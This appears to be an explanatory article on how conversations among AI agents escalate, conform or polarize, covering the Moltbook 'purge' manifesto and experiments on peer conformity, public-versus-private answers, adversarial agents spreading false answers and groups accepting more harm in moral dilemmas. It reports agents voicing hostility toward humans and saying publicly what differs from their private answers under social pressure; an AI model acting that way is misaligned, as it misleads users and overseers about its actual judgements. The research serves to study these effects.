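# Escalation and Polarization in Conversations Between AI Agents, and What Group Talk Shows About a Single Model

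## Group talk, single-model dispositions and the human precedent

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, with standing instructions and often with memory or tools, so that it can post and act without a person typing each request. Many agents now read and answer one another in forums, in simulations and in pairs. Their conversations often, but not always, become more extreme, dramatic or uniform than the answer the same model gives to the same question alone, and researchers have begun to measure when this happens and by how much. These findings raise the question of what a reader can conclude about any one model when a group of agents produces hostile talk.

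The question reached the public in early 2026, soon after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. In a thread titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", an agent named "Evil" declared humans a failure, made "of rot and greed" (The Express Tribune, *Moltbook*). Some readers took the thread for role-play, while others saw a "Skynet" moment, a reference to the film AI that tries to eradicate humanity (The Express Tribune, *Moltbook Mirror*). A science website ran the purge as a headline, and Elon Musk announced "the very early stages of the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Commentators cited the posts as evidence of emergent machine intelligence, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced the viral stories overwhelmingly to human prompting.

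### What a disposition is

A glass is fragile before anyone strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and they usually define a disposition by a stimulus condition (being struck) and a manifestation (breaking). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several competing accounts, of which David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's suits language models best. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases that fall under C. This allows for degrees, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases.

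For a language model, C is a stated range of situations and M is a kind of output, such as a hostile message. The strength of the disposition is then a weighted average:

disposition to M across C = Σ w(c) × P(M | c)

Here P(M | c) is the probability that the model produces M in situation c, and w(c) is the weight the evaluator gives that situation. The formula uses a probability because models usually choose their wording partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a mild reply one time and a hostile one the next. A single post is one draw from one situation. If a model writes something hostile in 3 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, someone who has seen only one of those three knows little more than that the probability is above zero in some situation.

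The weak point of Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions is how to weight the cases, because nobody has a principled way to count the endless ways of striking a glass. An evaluator of models can avoid this problem by choosing a list of prompts, weighting them equally and reporting a figure for that list. This works, but a different list can give a different figure, so the claim "this model is hostile" is incomplete unless it specifies the situations it covers.

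Philosophers have also shown that behaviour can mislead about dispositions. David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any styrofoam dish on hearing it struck. The dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it, but it isn't fragile; the Hater makes it mimic fragility. Similarly, a thread full of grievances could make a mild-mannered model seem hostile. Circumstances can also hide a disposition. Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking, and an instruction to stay polite could keep a hostile tendency from showing, so a clean record in solo testing doesn't rule one out.

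Some philosophers dispute the verdict on the styrofoam dish. Sungho Choi holds that a dish with the Hater nearby is disposed to break when struck, but lacks the disposition to break when struck with no Hater around. This description is more useful for agents because it separates two claims that an experimenter can test. The first is that a model writes hostile messages in threads that are already hostile, and the second is that it writes them when nobody else has. Moltbook's manifestos, so far as agents wrote them unprompted, are direct evidence about the first claim. Readers who thought the manifestos showed what the models want were also assuming the second. Both claims matter to anyone who plans to deploy agents among other agents.

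### How context shapes a reply

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each continuation of a text is. The text the model continues is called its context, and it consists of the operator's instructions, any persona, and every earlier message that the software passes in. Kahn points out that the models on Moltbook had already been trained and did not learn from what they read there. Any change in their behavior during a thread therefore came through the context.

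Instructions and personas alone change a model's behaviour a lot. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares how well models' behaviour fits given values, ran five models under five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and computed a trust score for each of the 25 combinations. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. *EigenBench* interprets the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, but the split depends on the choice of personas, and blander ones would have left more of the variance to the models.

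Smaller changes in the situation also affect a model's answers. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested eight models by placing each personality description in five different situations and recording whether the model picked the answer typical of someone high or low on the trait. A model's five answers often split three to two. All five agreed for only about 12% of the descriptions on one trait, and for about 61% on another. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, the result fits what psychologists find in people, whose traits are averages around which behaviour varies with the situation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) applies this idea to conversational agents, where the same persona prompt can be expressed quite differently in different contexts.

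Other agents' messages are more context of the same kind, except that models wrote them. In an invented example, four agents running the same model under the same instructions each post one message in a thread titled "What is your working day like?" The first agent writes that its user made it redo a summary six times. The second receives the title and that complaint, and adds that its own user never says thanks. The third, with two complaints in its context, writes that users treat agents as disposable. The fourth receives the title, two complaints and a generalisation, and proposes that agents stop answering.

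Each reply is a modest continuation of the text above it. But the last message is a draw from P(reply | instructions, title, messages 1 to 3), and a reader who quotes it as the model's view of its users treats it as a draw from P(reply | instructions, title). An experimenter can estimate the second distribution by running the fourth agent many times with the same instructions and title but none of the other messages. The replies from these runs are the solo baseline.

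The solo baseline still contains the instructions and the title, which can prompt dramatic output by themselves. Kahn attributes the talk of secret channels on Moltbook to training text that includes a great deal of science fiction and Reddit, which makes a request for privacy a statistically likely thing for a bot to post on a Reddit for bots. If that is right, an agent told that it is on such a forum would sound odder than one answering a customer, even before any peer had posted. Dhruv Batra, who worked on a 2017 Facebook experiment with negotiating chatbots, says peers add to the effect, because one bot's post about robot consciousness enters the context of every bot that reads it and prompts more of the same.

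### Four effects that look alike

People describe all of this as agents "radicalizing" one another, but that word covers four different things that can occur separately. Each needs its own measurement.

Group polarization, or a shift toward an extreme, occurs when a group moves further after discussion in the direction it already leaned. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual criterion: all members start on one side of a neutral point, and their average position is further from that point after discussion than before. Suppose five agents answer alone on a scale from −5 to +5 and score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. If they score 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 after talking, the mean has risen from 2 to 4 and the group has polarized, though the spread of scores is the same.

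Uniformity is about how widely the agents' positions are spread. The same five agents could all end at 2, which would remove their differences but leave the mean unchanged. To show this kind of convergence, an experimenter compares the variance among agents after discussion with the variance among repeated solo answers, because copies of one model may differ only by chance to begin with. Convergence also does not show why the agents became alike. One candidate cause is conformity (taking up a position because peers hold it), which needs controls of its own.

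The two effects are easy to confuse in a group that starts out divided. Four agents at +2 and one at −2 average 1.2. If the dissenter moves to +2, the average rises to 2, and the group looks more extreme though nobody went beyond +2. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed human experiments in *Group-Induced Extremization* and proposed that much of the reported extremity came from a minority moving to the majority's side. The term "polarisation" adds to the confusion because, as *Knowledge through social networks* points out, writers use it both for opinions drifting apart within a group and for a whole group moving toward an extreme, and the two uses are often at odds.

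Escalation is a rise in intensity or hostility from one turn to the next. Two agents that argue opposite sides can grow more insulting while neither changes its position. To measure escalation, researchers can have raters or software score each message for hostility without knowing the message order, then test whether the scores rise with turn number. A control thread on the same topic with a neutral opening shows how much of the rise comes from the topic.

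Detecting whether groups amplify a small initial bias requires running many groups. Suppose a model, asked alone a thousand times, prefers option A in 55% of its answers, and 90% of separate groups end up favouring A. The group process has amplified the lean, but part of the increase comes from taking a majority. The majority among five independent answers favours A about 59% of the time, and among 101 such answers about 84%. Only the excess over the figure for the group's size is due to interaction. A second check is to plant an opening message for B. If the groups then end at B, the final position depends on who happened to speak first.

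### Group polarization in people

The shift toward extremes surprised psychologists, because research on conformity had suggested that groups pull their members toward a moderate average. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave people dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a shaky new firm, and asked for the lowest odds of success at which they would advise taking the risk. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, they accepted lower odds than they had alone. For some years this "risky shift" seemed peculiar to decisions about risk.

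The effect turned out to be more general than a shift toward risk. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that discussion strengthened French students' favourable attitudes to President de Gaulle and their unfavourable attitudes to Americans, and the name group polarization dates from that work. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, discussion makes groups that lean toward risk riskier and groups that lean toward caution more cautious. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) counted more than 200 studies in which discussion polarized people who shared an initial inclination. Some of the shifts that Gabbay and colleagues list are toward greater hostility to an out-group, which is uncomfortably close to the Moltbook case.

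Two explanations have dominated. According to persuasive arguments theory, every issue has a pool of arguments, and each person knows only some of them. People mostly voice the arguments that favour their own side, so a group that leans one way hears many new reasons to lean further. In support, Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people shifted after reading new arguments without learning anyone's position. According to social comparison theory, people want to look good, and they like to see themselves as somewhat better than average in whatever direction their group admires. When they discover that the others already share their view, they move further in that direction to stay ahead of the others. This theory also has support, since people sometimes shift after seeing only the distribution of others' answers, without any discussion.

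Researchers disagreed for years over whether groups polarize because members hear new arguments or because they compare themselves with one another. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the first explanation, contending that social comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient. The clearest test used groups split into two equal and opposed halves. If comparison drives polarization, rivalry for approval within each half should widen the gap between them, whereas if arguments do, hearing unfamiliar ones should narrow it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the gap shrank greatly and the ordinary polarization effect was present but much smaller. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled evidence from both camps, largely settled the dispute by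 concluding that both processes operate. Arguments count for more on questions with a right answer and in private responses, while comparison counts for more on matters of judgement and in public responses.

Neither theory correctly predicts how every group will shift. Gabbay and colleagues had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on American football games. They found a significant shift toward risk only for bets on one side, whereas both theories would predict a shift for bets on either side. Shifts were also larger when all three members could talk to one another than when messages passed along a chain.

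### What could carry over to copies of one model

Persuasive arguments theory can still apply to copies of a single model, even though they can all produce the same arguments. Each reply uses only a few of those arguments, and the selection is partly random, so one copy can raise arguments that another has not.

As a toy example, suppose a model's stock holds ten arguments, seven for a proposal and three against, and each copy of the model comes up with three at random. One copy alone has on average 2.1 arguments for and 0.9 against in its context, a margin of 1.2. After five copies have posted, the thread contains on average about 5.8 distinct arguments for and 2.5 against. The margin has grown to 3.3, but the proportion in favour is still 70%. Discussion therefore shifts the model's stance if the stance follows the margin, but not if it follows the proportion. In people, the number of arguments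 helps predict the size of the shift. If copies, like people, post mainly the arguments on the side they favour, the thread drifts toward seven arguments for and none against, so the proportion in favour rises too.

A single copy that drew three arguments five times would collect the same list as the group. An experimenter who compares a long discussion with one short solo answer may therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of the group. A fair solo baseline lets the single copy write as much as the group did.

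Brauer and colleagues arranged 35 groups of four people so that how often a person stated a view was nearly independent of how often that person heard others on the same issue. Stating a view more often made it more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members picked up each other's arguments, and a second experiment confirmed this by instructing groups to do so or to avoid it. Copies of one model are likely to reuse each other's arguments without any instruction, because they tend to generate the same ones. The conditions for the effect are therefore all present, but whether repetition in a context window affects a model as it affects a person is still an open empirical question.

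Social comparison is harder to apply to copies of one model. It requires members who notice where the others stand and want to appear a step ahead of them, and being copies doesn't give them that wish. The explanation needs a further assumption, for instance that training on human forum posts taught the model to imitate people outdoing one another, or that tuning for users' approval left it inclined to please whoever is reading. Both are plausible, and going by Isenberg's review, a public forum where agents discuss their place in the world is the kind of setting where the people they imitate would compare themselves most. Following the human experiments, researchers could test for social comparison by showing the copies only the others' ratings, without any arguments, and checking whether they move beyond those ratings.

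Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists corroboration as a third mechanism beside the classic two. People become more confident, and therefore more extreme, when others agree with them. This is partly reasonable when those people reached their views separately. Agreement among copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because whatever misled one copy probably misled the others. A model that treated this agreement as independent opinion would become more confident when its own view was repeated.

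## Peer influence separated from a model's own instability

The simplest test of peer influence is to ask an agent a question, show it what other agents answered, ask again and count the changes. That count is too high because some agents would have changed their answers without seeing their peers' answers, either by chance or because a request to reconsider can itself hint that the first answer was wrong. Measuring the peers' share of the changes requires a no-peer control, in which the agent gets the same request but sees no other agent's answer.

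### One question asked again in three ways

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had second-round data. With five agents per question, this gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

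Every pair then went through three separate second rounds, each starting from the same first answer. One prompt gave the agent its own previous answer and asked it to reconsider. Another added the four other agents' answers, and a third also added their reasoning. The wording was otherwise the same, and no prompt mentioned a majority or consensus.

Agents that reconsidered alone changed their answer in 36.98% of pairs. The rate was 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.56% when they saw the reasoning too. Without the agents that reconsidered alone as a control, the whole 46.85% would have looked like peer influence.

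The rate of change was about 10 percentage points higher when agents could see peers' answers than when they were alone. This difference can understate peer influence, since peers' answers may also keep an agent from changing its answer. Of the pairs, 1,094 were stable alone but changed when peers' answers were visible, while 581 changed alone but were stable with them visible. The 10 points are the difference between these two groups, and chance accounts for an unknown part of both.

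Hao and colleagues therefore classify pairs one at a time. A pair counts as strict conformity if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, changed it when it saw the peers' answers, and changed it to an answer that one of those peers had given. The rate leaves out every pair that was unstable alone:

strict-conformity rate = strict-conformity pairs / pairs stable alone = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%

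Another 487 pairs adopted a peer's answer only when it came with the reasoning, which looks more like persuasion.

The 29.3% still contains some noise, because each pair had only one no-peer run. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three identical first-round calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent that kept its answer in its one solo run could change it in the next run and match a peer's answer by chance. Running the no-peer version twice would show how often this happens, and that placebo rate should be subtracted from the 29.3%. The definition also errs in the other direction, since it ignores any influence on agents that changed their answers when alone.

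### How much models change their answers alone

GPT-4o's 37% figure for solo changes depends on the choice of questions and the wording of the prompt. It comes only from questions on which the five agents disagreed, which are likely to be the ones the model is least sure about. Over all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when the prompt asked them to answer again and 16.7% when it asked them to reconsider.

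Models differ even more. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro for GPT-4o and two newer models, each tested on the questions on which its own five agents disagreed. For the two newer models, the last column is calculated from the event counts that Hao and colleagues report.

| Model | Questions used | Changed when reconsidering alone | Strict conformity among stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
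| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus agents changed 47.8% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers, but 74.1% without seeing them. A before-and-after comparison alone would badly mislead here, because the 47.8% would look like strong peer influence. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers constrained a model that is very unstable when prompted to reconsider.

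Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer can also affect how often it gives in to its peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* always left that answer in view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding it raised the rate at which one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in from 8% to 89%. An agent whose earlier posts are no longer in its context, for instance because the thread is long, could therefore look far more conformist than it would with those posts in view.

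### When following peers corrects an error

Of the 960 strict-conformity changes, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. These counts understate how readily agents accept a correction, because about half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer. After adjusting for how many peers backed an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents with such a peer adopted the right answer 8.75 percentage points more often than agents that started out right adopted a wrong one.

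Across all eight combinations of model and test, corrections were at least as common as new errors, but only the main GPT-4o result clearly differs from an even split. Individual agents' accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after solo reconsideration and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was no more accurate, at 77.35% in both cases. The exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

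Telling agents not to change their answers merely because others had chosen differently reduced both helpful and harmful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The conformity rate is therefore a poor measure of distortion unless the experimenter also knows which answers were right.

### Public statements and private answers

An agent that agrees with the others in a discussion may give a different answer elsewhere. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong about the lengths of lines. Psychologists distinguish such public compliance from private acceptance, in which the person's own judgement changes. Experimenters can look for the same gap in agents by asking each one a question in a separate call and not showing its reply to the others.

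In an early study, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents national identities and had groups of five discuss survey questions on international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Agents that began a debate as the only dissenter changed their private answer afterwards in 46% of cases, mostly to the group's position. Many other agents voiced the group's view during the discussion but returned to their original one in private.

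The experiment had no re-ask control, but results from the unanimous groups suggest that one might have found some instability. When all five agents started with the same answer, 14.5% of their private answers still changed. Baltaji and colleagues also found that first speakers often changed position before anyone else had spoken, especially in groups with more varied opinions. They interpreted this as conformity to expected pressure. Instability could explain part of it, because questions that divide the personas may also be ones on which each persona's own answer varies.

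*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the time gap between the two answers by collecting both from the same conversation history. Two agents running the same model discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, over five rounds, and at each turn the agent gave one answer off the record and one in public. The two answers disagreed in about 3% of turns at baseline and in roughly 40% when the scenario gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a risk to its career. Chance variation would already be included in the 3%, so it can explain little of the rise. When the pressure came from a shared past, the rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record answers as the models' true beliefs.

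Agents can also hold a false answer privately more often than they endorse it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), by Huang, Zou and colleagues, ten agents discussed one factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them acting as adversaries who kept asserting the same false answer. At the end, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately gave that answer with no adversaries, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. With three adversaries, ordinary agents held the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns after they had seen the claim, but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Most of those who held it privately without endorsing it hedged or ignored the claim.

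Huang and colleagues had prompted agents to base their private answers on both their own knowledge and the discussion, so they checked whether those answers merely summarised the discussion. When they asked for the agent's own view instead, the final share fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. They compare the pattern to minority influence in people, which shifts private judgement more than public behaviour. A simpler explanation is that nothing in this setting penalised disagreement, so agents had little reason to voice a claim they had picked up, whereas the scenarios of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents a reason to agree aloud. Under either explanation, a transcript can overstate or understate how much a discussion has changed its members' views.

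A private answer given after a discussion removes the audience, but the model still sees the recent conversation and can be influenced by it, so the answer isn't a solo baseline. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) provides a solo baseline by asking its private question before the discussion, with no group history in view, though only for beliefs that the experiment itself assigned. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) adds a control with neutral public comments to detect any effect of merely seeing public text. Across its nine models, ambiguous comments from peers could lead agents to abandon sound private judgements and converge on a public outcome that the group had not privately supported.

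Researchers can also look for a private side in a model's internal activity. *Silent Dissent* used statements that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, as "the currency of the country whose capital is Lima" depends on Peru. In all four models tested, agents that had given in to the majority still represented the unstated fact internally when their own earlier answer was hidden. Traces of the original premise can thus survive a public change of answer, though they don't necessarily affect what the model says next.

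### Majority size, expertise and length

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many peers it takes to sway an agent. One agent read five peers' answers and then decided, with between zero and five of the peers instructed to defend a particular wrong answer. Most models handled one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed at three, when the wrong answer gained a majority. With five, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Part of the collapse probably comes from the prompt, which instructed the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed the majority was doing roughly what it had been told to do.

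*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests more cleanly how the number of correct peers affects a model's accuracy. Hao and colleagues selected 250 questions on which GPT-4o had given a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, then varied only the answers of four invented peers. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer had the right answer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three, so the largest jump came when the wrong answer lost its majority.

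Asch found that a single ally greatly reduces a person's conformity, but an ally made little difference to the GPT-3.5 agents that Baltaji and colleagues studied. Agents in a minority of two changed their private answer in 43.5% of debates, compared with 46% for lone dissenters.

The number of agents on each side doesn't explain why a single adversary moved so many agents in the ten-agent discussions of Huang and colleagues. One likely reason is repetition, since that adversary made its claim over 16 rounds, while the peers in *Social Dynamics* each gave one answer. Another is weak opposition. With three adversaries present, agents that still held the right answer rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. The share of ordinary agents that ended up with the false answer was 45.6% when the discussion had one ordinary agent and 39.3% when it had nine, a difference that was not statistically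 significant.

The false answer also spread among the ordinary agents. With three adversaries, an agent's chance of adopting it in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent held it to 66% when five or more did. Some of that rise may come from the questions, since if the model knows a fact poorly, all its copies would abandon it at about the same time.

Ko and colleagues tested perceived expertise without giving any peer a title. They varied the model running the adversarial peers, so the deciding agent had to respond to the quality of the arguments. Adversaries running the larger Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to a Qwen2.5 7B agent than copies of the 7B model did. On several tasks, they also misled Qwen agents more than adversaries running GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, did. Ko and colleagues suggest that an argument is more persuasive when its style is similar to the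 agent's own. If so, copies of one model would be unusually persuasive to one another, which matters for forums where many agents share a model.

When a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks, by about 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 14B on questions whose text contained the answer. But longer text does not sway every model. Hao and colleagues tested questions they had picked because GPT-4o was easily misled on them. Adding generic filler that resembled reasoning raised GPT-4o's rate of adopting a wrong answer from 64.8% to 78.2%, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 23.8% to 11.8%. A specific but mistaken argument for the wrong answer raised adoption above the filler level in both models and in Qwen3-Plus.

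### Choices with no right answer

When a question has a right answer, following peers can be a sensible use of information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer: whether a meeting should display a banana or an apple. The prompt assigned the model a preference, said that a few other participants wanted the other fruit, and announced either a named or an anonymous ballot. Four of six models followed the others more often when the ballot was named, and a fifth did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluation. Comparing the two ballots isolates the effect of being watched, but only on a preference that the prompt had assigned.

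Agents may agree with their peers without feeling anything like social pressure. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared agents with human groups solving problems. They found that when an agent asked its peers for their opinions, the group quickly agreed, without the critical discussion that people usually have first. They attribute this to the way the agents interact rather than to interpersonal pressure. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) had agents debate contentious topics and found that those that began neutral tended to side with larger groups and more intelligent agents.

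Most of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer and from one or a few rounds of exchange, often with peers scripted to be wrong. None of these experiments measured hostility. An agent choosing among fixed options can only keep its answer or switch, whereas a thread's tone can become slightly harsher with each message, and there is no answer key for tone. The no-peer control still works for tone, because if a single agent's posts grow harsher when it writes a whole thread by itself, that part of the escalation did not come from peers.

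## Small-group discussions and shifts toward an extreme

When a question has no right answer, an experimenter can measure how far and in which direction peers moved an agent's reply, but not whether they improved it. Human groups usually move further in the direction they already leaned. Small groups of agents are less predictable. In some experiments they moved against their initial lean, and in others they split or hardly moved. These results differ partly because the experiments set up the discussion differently.

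### Moral dilemmas discussed by copies of one model

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three Qwen models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). Working alone, each model read the scenario, wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the scenario for six rounds and ended each message with a rating. The researchers prompted them to aim for a consensus and to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it.

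Groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than solo agents did. Keshmirian and colleagues express the shift as a number β on a log-odds scale:

odds that a group agent rates above any point k = e^β × odds that a solo agent does

Across all the main dilemmas, β was 0.31 (standard error 0.046). For personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, it was 0.594. There was no significant change for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. A β of 0.594 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so if a solo agent had a 30% chance of rating an act above the midpoint, an agent in a group would have about a 44% chance. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly.

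The shift appeared in all six models on the main dilemmas, though for GPT-4.1 only in triads. It did not appear in a separate set of dilemmas that contrasts harm done by acting with harm allowed by not acting. The table gives β for each model. A positive β means that groups accepted more harm, and "n.s." means not significant.

| Model | Main dilemmas | Harm by action | Harm by omission |
|---|---|---|---|
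| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 0.45 (n.s.) | −1.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | −0.24 (n.s.) | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | −1.23 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 0.47 (borderline) |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 1.59 | 0.33 (n.s.) |

Qwen3 and QwQ have the same estimate and standard error for harm by action, which looks like a copying mistake. Even without those values, the table shows that discussion made some models stricter on some kinds of dilemma.

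On average, the groups did not polarize. Alone, the models leaned toward calling the harm unacceptable, with mean ratings on personal dilemmas between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ). Polarization would have made the groups stricter, but they became more lenient. Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good after discussing such dilemmas, so the result resembles a human effect other than polarization.

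Persuasive arguments theory could still explain the shift if a model's ratings and its arguments support different conclusions. Safety training might teach a model to rate direct harm low but leave it able to produce many reasons that excuse the harm, and a long discussion would bring those reasons out. This is a guess, and the experiment doesn't test it.

After the sixth round, each agent received the transcript and wrote a private argument with a final rating, which the prompt said the others would not see. Keshmirian and colleagues do not report these ratings separately, so it is unknown how much of the average shift remained in private. The shift did remain in the one discussion they print in full, where two agents considered a case in which an enemy doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children he will experiment on. The agents' ratings went from 2 and 3 at the start to 6 and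 6 at the end of the public discussion, and their private ratings were 7 and 6.

That transcript also suggests that the agents may have pushed the ratings up by repeating and building on each other's arguments. In the second round, one agent called the parent's choice an act of "moral resilience", and every later message repeated the phrase. Both agents had agreed on 5 by the third round. In the fourth, the same agent wrote that their scores might still be too low and moved to 6, and its partner followed a round later. The first agent repeated the suggestion twice more but stayed at 6. Its partner then took up the suggestion in its private reflection and moved to 7. Brauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose views became more extreme when they repeated them and borrowed one another's arguments. But one transcript can only illustrate the process.

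The language became calmer as the ratings rose. An emotion classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments, and the share labelled neutral rose from 37% to 51%. Software that scores messages for hostility would have missed this shift, because the agents accepted more harm while using milder words.

A solo agent wrote one argument, while a pair wrote twelve messages and was told to reach consensus, so the greater length or the instruction could explain part of the shift.

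Keshmirian and colleagues also examined why the shift occurs. They cite a modelling study in which human groups accepted more harm because they gave more weight to consequences, but conclude that the agents' reasons vary by model, with some groups becoming less sensitive to norms and others more impartial between people. The impartiality results are hard to interpret because Keshmirian and colleagues report a rise across all models, yet their estimates by model are negative for five of the six. If positive values mean a rise here, as they do for the main dilemmas, the clearer change is in tolerance for using harm as a means, which rose significantly in five of the six models.

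### A test in which the average hardly moved

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, built a closer copy of Moscovici and Zavalloni's classic 1969 experiment with humans. Four agents received starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, a mean of 1.5. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave an individual rating. Group polarization would have raised the mean above 1.5. Liu and colleagues ran this 24 times, eight on each of three models, and varied the wording of the prompts.

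The mean moved by −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across runs. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final mean lay between 1 and 2, which looks like compromise. If the runs count as independent, the standard error is about 0.11, so the data are compatible with an average shift from roughly −0.33 to +0.15, but not with a strong general tendency toward the extreme.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by adding one sentence to every agent's profile. Some of these sentences came from theories of polarization. One made agents more willing to agree with an argument they had not heard before. It raised the shift by 0.19 points, which was not enough to establish an effect. Another made agents prefer speaking their minds to taking a middle position. Discussions became two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Only a sentence about not wanting to hold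 the group up had an established effect, lowering the shift by 0.23 points.

The baseline discussions ended as soon as a group agreed, so they averaged only 2.5 speaking turns, fewer than one per agent. Both the stopping rule and the short discussions make a null result more likely. Under the same rule, the pair in the moral-dilemma transcript would have stopped at 5 instead of going on to 6. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, since the longer discussions did not polarize either.

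The other feature is that the agents defended numbers the experimenters had given them. Four agents spread evenly from 0 to 3 can easily compromise in the middle, whereas copies that start from the model's own view have little to compromise on. This could explain why groups moved in one experiment and not in the other, but Liu and colleagues tried narrower spreads of starting ratings while setting up the test, and those groups did not polarize.

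### Echo chambers and the model's default view

In an early experiment, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) controlled which opinions each agent heard. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Each of 100 agents started with an assigned stance from −2 to +2 and a short reason for it, and the five stances were equally common. One topic was whether AI should have human rights, and the other was whether a master's graduate should go on to a doctorate or find a job. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and restated its own.

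A parameter α determined how strongly agents heard from their own side. An agent with stance s_i above zero heard an agent with stance s_j with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−α(s_j − s_i)))

For an agent at +1, a peer at +2 is about 3.4 times as likely to appear as a peer at −2 when α is 0.5 (the weaker echo chamber), and about 15 times as likely when α is 1 (the stronger one). On the first turn, when stances are evenly spread, the opinions the agent hears average about 0.6 in the weaker chamber and about 1.05 in the stronger one. The weaker chamber therefore pulls a moderate agent toward the centre, while in the stronger one the average opinion it hears is close to its own.

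In the weaker chamber, the agents mostly converged on one stance. On AI rights, GPT-3.5 agents settled on "better not to give" and GPT-4 agents on "absolutely must not give". In the stronger chamber, GPT-4 agents split toward both extremes on both topics, though most ended up against AI rights. Ohagi calls this split polarization, meaning that opinions drift apart.

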